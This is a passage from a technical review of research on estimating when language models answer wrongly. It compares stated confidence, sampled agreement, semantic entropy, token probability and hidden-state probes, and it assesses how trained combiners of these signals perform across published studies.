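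For scale, a predictor that only divides the questions into two equal halves would match the resolution of stated confidence if the model were right on 46% of one half and 10% of the other. It would match the resolution of agreement if those figures were 53% and 3%.

Stated confidence has a low ECE because its calibrated value stays near the overall accuracy. In nine of the ten cells, that value never rises above 0.5.

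The table probably understates how much worse stated confidence is than the other two signals. Ghosh and colleagues excluded it from any cell where the model used fewer than three distinct values, and it was present in only 12 of the 30 cells, so its worst cases are missing. Calibrating within cells also gives each signal some resolution, however well it separates correct from incorrect answers within a cell, because the calibrated signal reflects that some cells are easier than others. Agreement also had an advantage over the probe, since it used ten sampled answers while the probe used only the question.

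### Three ways of asking for confidence

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence depends on the wording of the request. Besides the five labels, they asked for a number from 0 to 100 and offered a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If all three requests measure the same confidence, they should rank the questions similarly. The test required a rank correlation of at least 0.60.

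| Pair of formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and labels | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Labels and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

The correlations are weak partly because the stated confidence numbers vary so little. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which limits how strongly they can correlate with the other signals. But the two signals other than stated confidence also correlate at only 0.247. The models' choices to answer or pass were also inconsistent with their stated confidence. Under this scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that is 90% confident should always answer. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

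When the signals are combined, a weight fitted to stated confidence under one wording of the confidence question may not suit another wording. Changing the wording in effect replaces one of the combiner's inputs, even if the model and the questions it answers stay the same.

### Cues the signals share

Before calibration, stated confidence and the probe scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.086 over the test questions. After calibration within each cell, the correlation was 0.83. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to differences in difficulty between cells. Calibration pulls every signal towards the cell's accuracy, so even two useless signals would both be near 0.6 in a cell where the model gets 60% right and near 0.1 in one where it gets 10% right. Across the two cells they would look strongly correlated, even if they were unrelated within each one.

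The wording of the questions is another shared cue. Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier only on the words in each question, giving rare words more weight. They compared it with the probe at the earliest layer where the probe became informative, defined as an AUROC of at least 0.65 there and at the next depth tested. In 9 of the 11 factual-recall cells, the classifier did at least as well as the probe. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on obscure PopQA subjects, for example, the classifier scored 0.788 and the probe 0.697. An early-layer probe may therefore be partly detecting the kind of question, a cue that can fail in a new domain.

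Deeper layers did better. At its best layer, the probe beat the word-count classifier in all 11 recall cells, by 0.04 to 0.13. The choice of cells favored this result, because a cell only counted if the probe beat the classifier at some layer, but 24 of the 28 cells with probes met this and the other entry conditions. On GSM8K, the classifier was much weaker, at 0.50 to 0.63, while the best layers reached 0.68 to 0.75. Word counts therefore can't account for everything the probes detect, at least in mathematics.

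Ghosh and colleagues trained all the probes in this audit to predict whether a question's semantic entropy was above the median for its cell, not whether the answer was correct. Some of the moderate correlation they found between the probe and sampled agreement therefore comes from this choice of training target. Like agreement, such a probe would tend to miss a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. A probe trained on correctness might overlap less with agreement and might also rank answers better.

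*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports results for correctness probes on Gemma 3 4B and 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 and the entropy of the first answer token 0.701, while the probes ranged from 0.619 to 0.837 depending on the layer and token. The paper also lists 0.999 for self-consistency, but that figure is based on counting how many of ten samples were correct, which requires the answer key, so it isn't the AUROC of sampled agreement.

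### What stated confidence adds to token probability

Stated confidence is the weakest signal in both comparisons, but it can still be worth including if it carries information the other signals lack. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether it adds information beyond token probability. The main experiment used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B with its reasoning mode off, on multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of academic questions. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain.

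Stated confidence predicted whether the model abstained better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13 across the eight combinations of model and dataset. This difference alone doesn't prove that confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model's confidence is an imprecise estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever that estimate falls below a threshold. Confidence would then predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly.

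To separate the two explanations, Kumaran fitted a line that predicts stated confidence from token probability, and kept the residual, meaning the part the line doesn't explain. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, and token probability captured the real evidence, the residual would be noise and predict nothing. Kumaran also ran the test the other way round. These are the median AUROCs:

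| Residual | Predicting correctness | Predicting abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after removing token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, after removing stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

So beyond token probability, stated confidence mostly adds information about whether the model will stand by its answer, which is little help in predicting correctness. Any weighted sum of the two signals can be rewritten as a weighted sum of token probability and the residual, the part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't predict. If the signals are normally distributed and the residual has an AUROC of 0.5 for correctness, its best weight is zero, so combining the signals would not improve the prediction.

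The residual's AUROC for correctness also ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, so a fitted combiner would give it a positive weight on some combinations of model and dataset and a negative weight on others. A weight fitted on one dataset could easily make the ranking worse on the next. In a separate regression, the measures of stated confidence contributed a median of only 2% of the explained variation in correctness that no other signal supplied.

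These results depend on token probability being a good signal, which it is when a model picks an option letter straight away. It is less useful after a long chain of reasoning, because the model has usually settled on an answer by then and gives its letter a probability close to 1. Kumaran repeated the behavioural tests on four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-oss-120B. Stated confidence again predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, in 15 of 16 cases. But it predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven cases where both signals were available. Stated confidence may therefore be the better of the two signals in a reasoning model, even though it partly reflects something other than correctness.

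The results are also more favourable when stated confidence is combined with sampled agreement. Del and colleagues found that an equal-weight mix of the two beat either one alone. They also measured the rank correlation between the two signals in three reasoning models. It was low with two samples, rose with more samples, and was lower in mathematics than in other subjects. Combining the signals helped most where the correlation was lowest, as the formula for equally strong signals would predict. Which signal is stronger also varies by subject. With eight samples, stated confidence scored 0.832 on business questions and agreement scored 0.763, but on law questions agreement was ahead, with 0.668 against 0.594. The combined score was higher than either signal's in both subjects, at 0.861 for business and 0.681 for law.

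Stated confidence can match a probe's AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.758 for stated confidence and 0.756 for a probe in an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was also less robust on questions from outside the training distribution, and its AUROC fell to 0.587 on one such source, Al Jazeera.

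### Separate directions in the hidden states

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) provides further evidence by comparing linear probes for correctness and stated confidence in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over 50 samples, and another to predict the confidence it states when asked to rate itself without solving the problem. They then measured the cosine between the two probes' weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

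In Qwen2.5 7B, on test questions, one probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and another explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random vectors with the same number of dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the directions are close to unrelated.

Directions at right angles can still produce correlated scores if the hidden-state values they use rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar therefore ran further checks with ten directions each for accuracy and stated confidence, instead of one. The directions for one quantity explained at most about 6% of the variation in the other. When they removed the ten stated-confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer, so the overlap is small but not always negligible.

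Stated confidence is worth adding only if it predicts correctness, and the small overlap between its direction and the accuracy direction suggests that it predicts little in these models. Separate directions alone don't justify combining the signals, because pure noise would also be unrelated to the accuracy direction.

The relationship also changed with the prompt. Miao and Ungar found a confidence direction by comparing the average hidden states of high- and low-confidence cases, and found an accuracy direction in the same way. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the two directions had a cosine of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar describe this as reasoning contaminating the confidence signal, but they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.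 The wording of the request therefore seems to be enough to cause the reversal, which is another reason not to expect a combiner to keep working when the prompt changes.

Miao and Ungar use their probe to correct stated confidence rather than to supplement it. They adjust the model's hidden states until its stated confidence matches the probe's estimate. On MATH, this reduced expected calibration error from a range of 0.149–0.360 to 0.033–0.107. The corrected confidence is easier for a user to read, but most of its information about correctness comes from the probe.

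Kumaran found a similar separation in Gemma 4 31B. A probe applied just after the model answered predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, but a correctness probe reached only about 0.66. The cosine similarity between the two probes was −0.01. The correctness probe did about as well as a logistic regression on token probability and two forms of stated confidence. A model's commitment to an answer can affect probes too. *Not One Belief* (2026) finds that, in dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept.

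### Detecting an error is not the same as predicting a wrong answer

A probe can excel at the task it was trained for and still provide no information about whether an answer is correct. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and inserted a false result into an earlier step. They tested Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them with and without its reasoning mode. A probe distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case, and above 0.91 on types of error missing from its training data.

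Goel and colleagues then used the same probe to predict which of the false results would make the final answer wrong. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Stated confidence didn't help either. When asked for a score, the models gave scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low scores.

This is limited evidence about correctness probes. Goel and colleagues never trained this probe on final answers, so its failure doesn't show that the hidden states lack information about correctness. They also counted an answer as spoiled only if the model had been right without the false result. Only 23% to 31% of the standard models' answers to clean problems were right, so few could be spoiled, and the AUROCs are imprecise.

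*Unsure but Certain* (2026) includes the missing comparison, but for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. In these models too, a detector identified corrupted input almost perfectly (0.986) but ranked answers by correctness poorly (0.548). Adding it to the model's confidence raised the AUROC by only 0.006, to 0.581. A predictor that used all 4,096 numbers in the same hidden states reached 0.720, so the states contained information about correctness that did not lie along the direction that marks corrupted input.

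Two probes on the same model can therefore be very different inputs to a combiner. A probe can also transfer well to new kinds of error, as the one in Goel and colleagues' experiment did, and still be useless for predicting correctness.

### Which signal catches which error

If the signals have different strengths, they should catch different kinds of error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong answers by what happened when they asked each question again in different words and with different settings. Some errors were fixable, meaning they went away under at least one rewording, while persistent errors remained under all of them. In a third group, the model never answered correctly but sometimes said it was unsure. With ten rewordings and no invitation to express doubt, about 62% of errors were fixable and 36% were persistent.

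They then applied 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Methods based on what the model says were the best at flagging admitted uncertainty and the worst at flagging persistent errors. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those based on hidden states were the best at flagging persistent errors, and they caught more of these than of the fixable ones. This is useful for combining signals, because persistent errors are the most likely to look the same in every sample, which makes them hard to detect from sampled agreement.

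The evidence for agreement is less direct. Kim and colleagues report that methods that compare samples did best at correcting fixable errors, which is a different task from detecting errors. The groups of methods are also small. Only two methods use the model's own statements, and one of those also uses hidden states, so a single unusual method could account for much of a difference between groups.

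Persistent errors remain hard for all of these methods to detect, so even signals with different strengths may all miss the same error. When Kim and colleagues invited the models to say "I don't know", the models admitted uncertainty in place of most of their persistent errors. On average, the seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the persistent errors that remained, compared with 36% of the fixable errors.

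### Features for uncertainty and features for incorrectness

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, compared the internal features associated with uncertainty and correctness in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a hidden state into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four options in a multiple-choice question. They labelled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest entropy "uncertain", and left out the rest.

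A feature counted as an uncertainty feature if it was more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones, and as an incorrectness feature if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. Features that met both conditions were called "confounded". In Llama, 700 features marked only uncertainty, 255 marked only incorrectness and 102 were confounded.

Patel and colleagues set the features to zero while the model answered, to see what they do. Removing a single uncertainty feature lowered Llama's accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points, while removing an incorrectness feature usually changed almost nothing. Removing 55 selected confounded features together raised accuracy by 1.1 points and cut the entropy by 75%. These results show that the three groups play different roles in the model.

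These differences are much less helpful for prediction. The pure incorrectness features, which should help with the confident errors that other signals miss, predicted correctness barely better than chance. The confounded features did best, and three of them from one layer reached an AUROC of 0.787 on held-out questions. But the model's output entropy, which takes almost no compute, reached 0.805. The confounded features overlap with uncertainty, which limits how much they are likely to add to an uncertainty signal such as entropy.

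The incorrectness features may be weak partly because some of them are flukes. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, and a feature that passed by chance would have no effect and no predictive value. The labels also depend on the cut-offs. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy and kept the middle half, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features retained their label, and most of the others were relabelled as confounded.

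## Adding a correctness probe to semantic entropy

Sampled agreement can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, so a probe on the hidden states is an obvious signal to pair with it. In an early comparison, *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Xiong, Santilli and colleagues, 2024) tested uncertainty methods on six models and six datasets, with two styles of prompt. Probes did well mainly on mathematics and truthfulness questions, while methods that sample several answers had a clear advantage only on knowledge questions. The scores from different methods were only moderately correlated. A simple combination of signals matched or beat the best existing methods, but it used only signals available from a single answer, so it left out semantic entropy.

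*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy combined with a correctness probe on four open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions based on research abstracts) and MedicalQA (open-ended versions of medical exam questions). Each model answered every question once with very little randomness, and another model graded that answer. Ten further answers, sampled with more randomness, were used to compute semantic entropy. The probe was a logistic regression on the model's hidden state at the end of the question.

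The combiner was a second logistic regression with two inputs, semantic entropy and the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is wrong. Phillips and colleagues trained a separate probe and combiner for each model and dataset, using 700 questions for training, 150 for calibration and 150 for testing. These are the AUROCs of the two inputs on TriviaQA, with the rank correlation between them:

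| Model | Probe | Semantic entropy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.750 | 0.823 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.884 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.54 |

Which signal is better depends on the model, even on the same kind of question. The correlations between the signals are low enough that combining them could help substantially, and these correlations overstate the overlap because they are computed over right and wrong answers together.

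### Wrong answers that the model repeats

Entropy is zero whenever all ten samples agree, so it can't rank those answers against each other. This is its main weakness, and it affects many of Qwen's answers to TriviaQA, both right and wrong. The probe gives these answers a wide range of scores and often assigns the wrong ones a higher risk.

The frequency of repeated errors depends on what counts as the same answer. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers per question on three factual datasets. When all three were wrong, they called the error repeated if at least two matched. For example, one model answered *Bleak House* all three times when asked for Dickens's final, unfinished novel. When they matched answers by shared words, repeated errors made up 59–77% of these cases for Qwen2.5 7B and 62–67% for Llama 3.1 8B. When they required each answer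 to imply the other, as semantic entropy does, the shares fell to 23–42% for Qwen and 37–56% for Llama.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a stricter definition that required all fifteen samples to agree with the main answer. They tested how well different methods separate these errors from right answers, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ, a science dataset.

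| Method | AUROC on repeated errors | AUROC on other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Entropy can do worse than guessing here because repeated errors have almost no entropy, while some right answers vary. This is partly true by definition, since agreement between answers is used both to identify repeated errors and to calculate entropy. Darshan and colleagues found the same problem in their data and rescored the answers with other measures of variation. The difference between repeated and varied errors shrank but didn't go away.

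The probe results are less circular and support adding a probe. They may be somewhat optimistic, though, because Tan and colleagues used only repeated errors as the wrong examples when training these probes. An ordinary correctness probe is trained on all kinds of error, so it might be less specialized in detecting repeated ones.

Using a larger model may not solve this problem. Tan and colleagues counted errors in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made about as many repeated errors as the smaller ones, though far fewer errors of other kinds. But different models seldom repeat the same errors. For example, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model that read the first model's answer, the in-domain AUROC on repeated errors rose to between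 0.81 and 0.93.

TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, is particularly hard for semantic entropy because models tend to state the misconceptions confidently. In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), semantic entropy from five samples had an AUROC of 0.58 on this dataset, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92. Average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, both far below the maximum of 1.61 for five samples.

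This comparison is imperfect because the probes judged right and wrong answers supplied by the dataset, while semantic entropy measures variation in answers that the model generates. The advantage of reading hidden states was also specific to misconceptions. On three ordinary datasets, Cho and colleagues found that P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2 7B, about the same as a simple classifier on the model's hidden states.

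### Answering only when the risk is low

Phillips and colleagues focused mainly on selective answering, where a system answers a question only if its risk score is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. As the threshold rises, coverage grows, and selective risk usually does too. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

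Ties at zero entropy matter a lot because an entropy threshold cannot separate the tied answers. Suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and 60 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones have zero entropy. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 80, so tightening the threshold cannot bring the error rate below 25%. If a probe can pick out a safer group of the 80, say 40 right answers and 4 wrong ones, the error rate falls to 9%, at a coverage of 22%.

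Phillips and colleagues summarized the curve by the area under it minus the area for an ideal ranking, which would accept every right answer before any wrong one. A lower excess area is better.

They also tested whether a system meets a target error rate. They chose the loosest threshold whose error rate on the 150 calibration questions was no higher than the target, then measured the error rate on the test questions. The target calibration error is the average absolute difference between the target and the test error rate, over targets from 5% to 30%. A value of 0.05 means that the test error rate differs from the target by an average of 5 percentage points, whether above or below it.

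This way of choosing a threshold has no safety margin. If a threshold accepts 40 calibration questions and 2 of the answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 15%. *COIN* (2025) uses such a bound to set its threshold, so that the error rate stays below the target with high probability on new questions of the same kind. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) includes the rule without a margin only as a baseline. Phillips and colleagues say they don't claim a guarantee.

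### Whether the merged score beat entropy

Ministral on BioASQ is the strongest example in favour of merging. With the entropy-based scores, the system could get its error rate down to 15% only by declining nearly every question, and it made far more errors than a strict target allowed. Scores that included the probe came much closer to the target. Adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced the excess area from 0.132 to 0.114, even though AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.791. AUROC weights all pairs of right and wrong answers equally, so an improvement among the most trusted answers may not raise it.

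The overall results are much more mixed. This table averages the four models:

| Dataset | Score | AUROC | Excess area | Target calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.094 | 0.084 |
| TriviaQA | Probe | 0.801 | 0.103 | 0.061 |
| TriviaQA | Merged | 0.839 | 0.078 | 0.053 |
| BioASQ | Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| BioASQ | Probe | 0.721 | 0.186 | 0.215 |
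| BioASQ | Merged | 0.744 | 0.162 | 0.156 |
| MedicalQA | Semantic entropy | 0.702 | 0.206 | 0.411 |
| MedicalQA | Probe | 0.659 | 0.236 | 0.491 |
| MedicalQA | Merged | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.494 |

Merging improved all three measures on TriviaQA, although the improvement in target calibration error came entirely from Gemma, whose error fell from 0.215 to 0.057. On BioASQ, merging barely changed the excess area and worsened the other two measures.

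Phillips and colleagues single out MedicalQA as the clearest exception to their generally positive results. The models got only 17% to 23% of its questions right, and the paper suggests that low accuracy makes the probe harder to calibrate. It also makes the targets hard to meet, because a system that is wrong about 80% of the time has to find a group of answers in which at most 30% are wrong.

Gemma's results on MedicalQA show how little a good ranking can help with this. The merged score had an AUROC of 0.789, against 0.701 for entropy, but its target calibration error was 0.657. Phillips and colleagues assign a system that declines every question the model's overall error rate, which was 0.827 for Gemma. Subtracting the average target from 0.827 gives roughly 0.65, close to the reported calibration error, so the system probably declined every question at every target. It would then have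 been useless, but it would also have made no errors, so 0.657 would be a misleading measure of its safety.

Averages hide large differences between models. This table shows how much AUROC changed when the probe was added to semantic entropy:

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.021 | −0.035 | −0.022 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.066 | +0.005 | +0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.033 | −0.016 | +0.088 |
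| Ministral 8B | −0.027 | −0.020 | −0.144 |

The merged score had a higher AUROC than entropy in only 5 of the 12 cases. Target calibration error also improved in 5 of 12, and excess area in 7. With 150 test questions, most of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the table doesn't support the paper's statement that merging consistently improves AUROC over the entropy baselines.

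That statement is more accurate for the paper's two weaker baselines. For instance, merging the probe with token probability beat token probability alone in 10 of 12 cases. But the merged score's AUROC was always within 0.015 of the probe's own, so nearly all of the improvement came from the probe, and a user could have dropped token probability.

### Why merging sometimes made the ranking worse

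The merged score beat the probe in all 12 cases but lost to semantic entropy in seven. A well-fitted combiner should rarely do worse than its better input on questions from its own training domain, since it can always give the weaker signal a small weight.

The likely cause is that Phillips and colleagues fitted the combiner on the same 700 questions they had used to train the probe, instead of on probe scores from held-out questions, so the combiner probably gave the probe too much weight. They acknowledge the problem but call the resulting bias mild, because they strongly penalized large weights in both classifiers.

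A rough calculation for Llama on TriviaQA suggests that the effect was not so mild. If the two signals were normally distributed, their overall correlation of 0.51 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.28 among right answers and among wrong answers. The best weighted sum would then have an AUROC of about 0.91, compared with 0.884 for entropy alone. The actual merged score got 0.863, as expected if the probe had nearly four times the weight of entropy, when the best weight would be about 0.6 times that of entropy. Semantic entropy isn't normally distributed, so these numbers are approximate, but they suggest that the two signals complemented each other and that the combiner weighted them badly.

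Phillips and colleagues also tried a small neural network as the combiner. It did about as well as logistic regression on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but worse on MedicalQA for all four models. A more flexible combiner can't fix this problem if it trains on the same inflated probe scores.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, avoided this problem by giving the combiner held-out scores. They also used a stronger baseline, which combined sampled agreement, token scores and the text of the question and answer, plus stated confidence on one of the two tasks. They added a probe of the hidden states to this baseline and measured the change in AUROC.

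The models were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and both tasks were about cybersecurity. One was a recall task, in which the model had to name the catalogue identifier for a technique or software weakness. A response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task was multiple choice.

| Task | Model | Baseline | Probe alone | Baseline plus probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
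| Recall | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Recall | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

Adding the probe helped in all four cases, and the 95% confidence interval for each gain excluded zero. In recall, where the probe was strongest on its own, it added at most 0.004 to the baseline. The baseline left little room for improvement there, because the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. Identifiers could appear in both the training and test questions, so part of that score may come from memorizing which ones were fake.

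In multiple choice, the merged score beat the baseline by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when Li and colleagues gave the baseline the model's full response instead of only the option it chose. The probe alone also beat the baseline for both models, and the merged score beat the probe by only 0.020 for Qwen and 0.015 for Llama. With held-out scores, a probe and output-based signals seem to carry some separate information, but combining them improves only slightly on the better of the two.

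### Cost and transfer

Phillips and colleagues write that their gains need no computation beyond a single forward pass. This is true of the version that replaces semantic entropy with a second probe trained to predict it, but not of the version that uses semantic entropy itself, which requires ten extra answers per question. On TriviaQA, the two-probe version had an average AUROC of 0.824, nearly the same as semantic entropy's 0.826. It did worse on BioASQ (0.732 against 0.760) and MedicalQA (0.662 against 0.702). The two-probe result may be the most useful one in the paper for someone who doesn't have the compute to sample ten answers.

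None of these results measure how well a combiner transfers to a new domain. Phillips and colleagues trained and tested each combiner on the same dataset, as did Li and colleagues. The best weights could easily differ between datasets. For Gemma, the probe was better than entropy on MedicalQA (0.755 against 0.701) but worse on BioASQ (0.746 against 0.777), although both datasets are about medicine and biology.

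The probe is also less reliable than semantic entropy when the questions come from a different dataset. Tan and colleagues' probes lost a moderate amount of accuracy between TriviaQA and SciQ, but Cho and colleagues found much larger losses when they trained probes only on TruthfulQA. Across eight models, the average AUROC on three other datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. On a fourth dataset, HaluEval, the probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

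Probes for the newer models generalized much better when trained on several datasets at once. For Qwen2 7B, the average AUROC on datasets left out of training rose from 0.66 to 0.91, though for the smallest GPT-2 model it stayed near 0.50. Phillips and colleagues trained each probe on a single dataset, so their probes may also generalize poorly, like those trained only on TruthfulQA.

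## Trained ensembles of sampled agreement, token probability and stated confidence

Developers can train a combiner, which researchers often call an ensemble, on sampled agreement, stated confidence and, where the provider returns it, token probability. This method doesn't need a probe, so it works even for closed models, whose hidden states outsiders can't read.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, convert every signal to a score between 0 and 1 and take a weighted average:

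score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

The ensemble's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, which include several measures of agreement among 15 samples, two measures of token probability, and ratings of the answer by the model that wrote it and by other language models. An optimizer searches for the weights that give the highest AUROC on a set of graded answers. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

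*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* reports in-domain results for six datasets and four models. The weighted average had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 18 of 24 cases, and a higher F1, which measures the quality of yes-or-no decisions at a chosen cut-off, in 16. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, Bouchard and Chauhan also tried combining the scores with logistic regression, but dropped it because most of the individual scores did better.

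### Thirty-two in-domain settings

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, ran a much broader test. They used four closed models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and nine datasets:

- **Short answers:** two sets of maths problems (BigMath and OpenR1-Math), SimpleQA, HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and DROP, a reading comprehension test. Each had 1,000 questions.
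- **Code:** two sets of programming problems from LiveCodeBench, 1,052 in total. An answer counted as right if it passed the test cases.
- **Long text:** paragraphs about 500 rivers and 84 edible mushrooms. Each paragraph contained about 32 separate claims, which the predictor scored one at a time.

Of the 19 individual scores reported for short answers, six use token probabilities, seven measure agreement among ten samples, and four use both. The remaining scores are P(True) and stated confidence on a six-level scale. For long text, the inputs were six measures of how widely the sampled paragraphs support a claim, plus P(True) and stated confidence.

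They tried four combiners: the weighted average above, logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They split each dataset at random 25 times, each time training on 70% of the questions and testing on the other 30%.

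With the two code sets pooled, there are 32 combinations of model and dataset. The best ensemble beat the best single score in 30 of them. It was slightly worse on BigMath with Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.850 to 0.857) and tied at 0.78 on SimpleQA with GPT-4o-mini.

Chauhan and colleagues chose the best single score using the test data, which they point out favours the baseline. But they also let the ensemble use whichever of the four combiners did best in each setting. The table removes that advantage by using the same combiner in every setting and comparing each of the four with the best single score. The comparisons use AUROCs published to two decimal places.

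| Combiner | Ahead | Tied | Behind | Average lead in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 24 | 5 | 3 | 0.023 |
| Logistic regression | 25 | 5 | 2 | 0.017 |
| Weighted average | 24 | 6 | 2 | 0.013 |
| Gradient boosting | 19 | 6 | 7 | 0.010 |

Choosing the best of the four combiners each time gives an average lead of 0.026, so the choice inflates the result a little. Merging still beats the baseline about three-quarters of the time with any combiner except gradient boosting. The baseline also has an advantage in this table because it is the best of up to 19 scores.

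The leads are small, and the published confidence intervals probably make them look more certain than they are. The intervals only cover variation between splits of the same questions, so they leave out the variation that new questions would add. Gemini 2.5 Flash got only about 60 of the 1,000 BigMath questions wrong, so a different 1,000 could change its AUROC noticeably.

### Graded answers and the choice of combiner

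Some ensembles trained on only about 100 graded answers beat the best single score. The weighted average usually stops improving after 100 to 200, and logistic regression after 200 to 300, although on OpenR1-Math it kept improving up to 400 or 500. The tree-based combiners need 300 to 500.

These figures depend on how often the model is wrong. In a sample of 100 BigMath answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, only about six would be errors, which is very few for fitting 19 weights. The figures are also counts of responses rather than claims, so they understate the grading needed for long text, where 50 paragraphs about rivers contain about 1,600 claims.

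Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the default because it does reasonably well everywhere and needs few labels. The random forest did better on some short-answer sets. On OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reached 0.90, compared with 0.85 for logistic regression and 0.80 for the weighted average. P(True) alone scored 0.86 there, better than two of the three combiners. The nonlinear rule clearly beat a weighted sum in this case, which couldn't happen if the signals were normally distributed with the same spreads and correlations among right answers as among wrong ones.

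For long text, they recommend logistic regression or the weighted average. That advice fits the mushroom paragraphs, but on the river set the random forest matched or beat logistic regression for all four models. The amount of data may matter more than the kind of text, since the river set has about 16,000 claims per model and the mushroom set only 2,700. Gradient boosting did poorly on long text, and for two models its AUROC on the river set fell as the training set grew.

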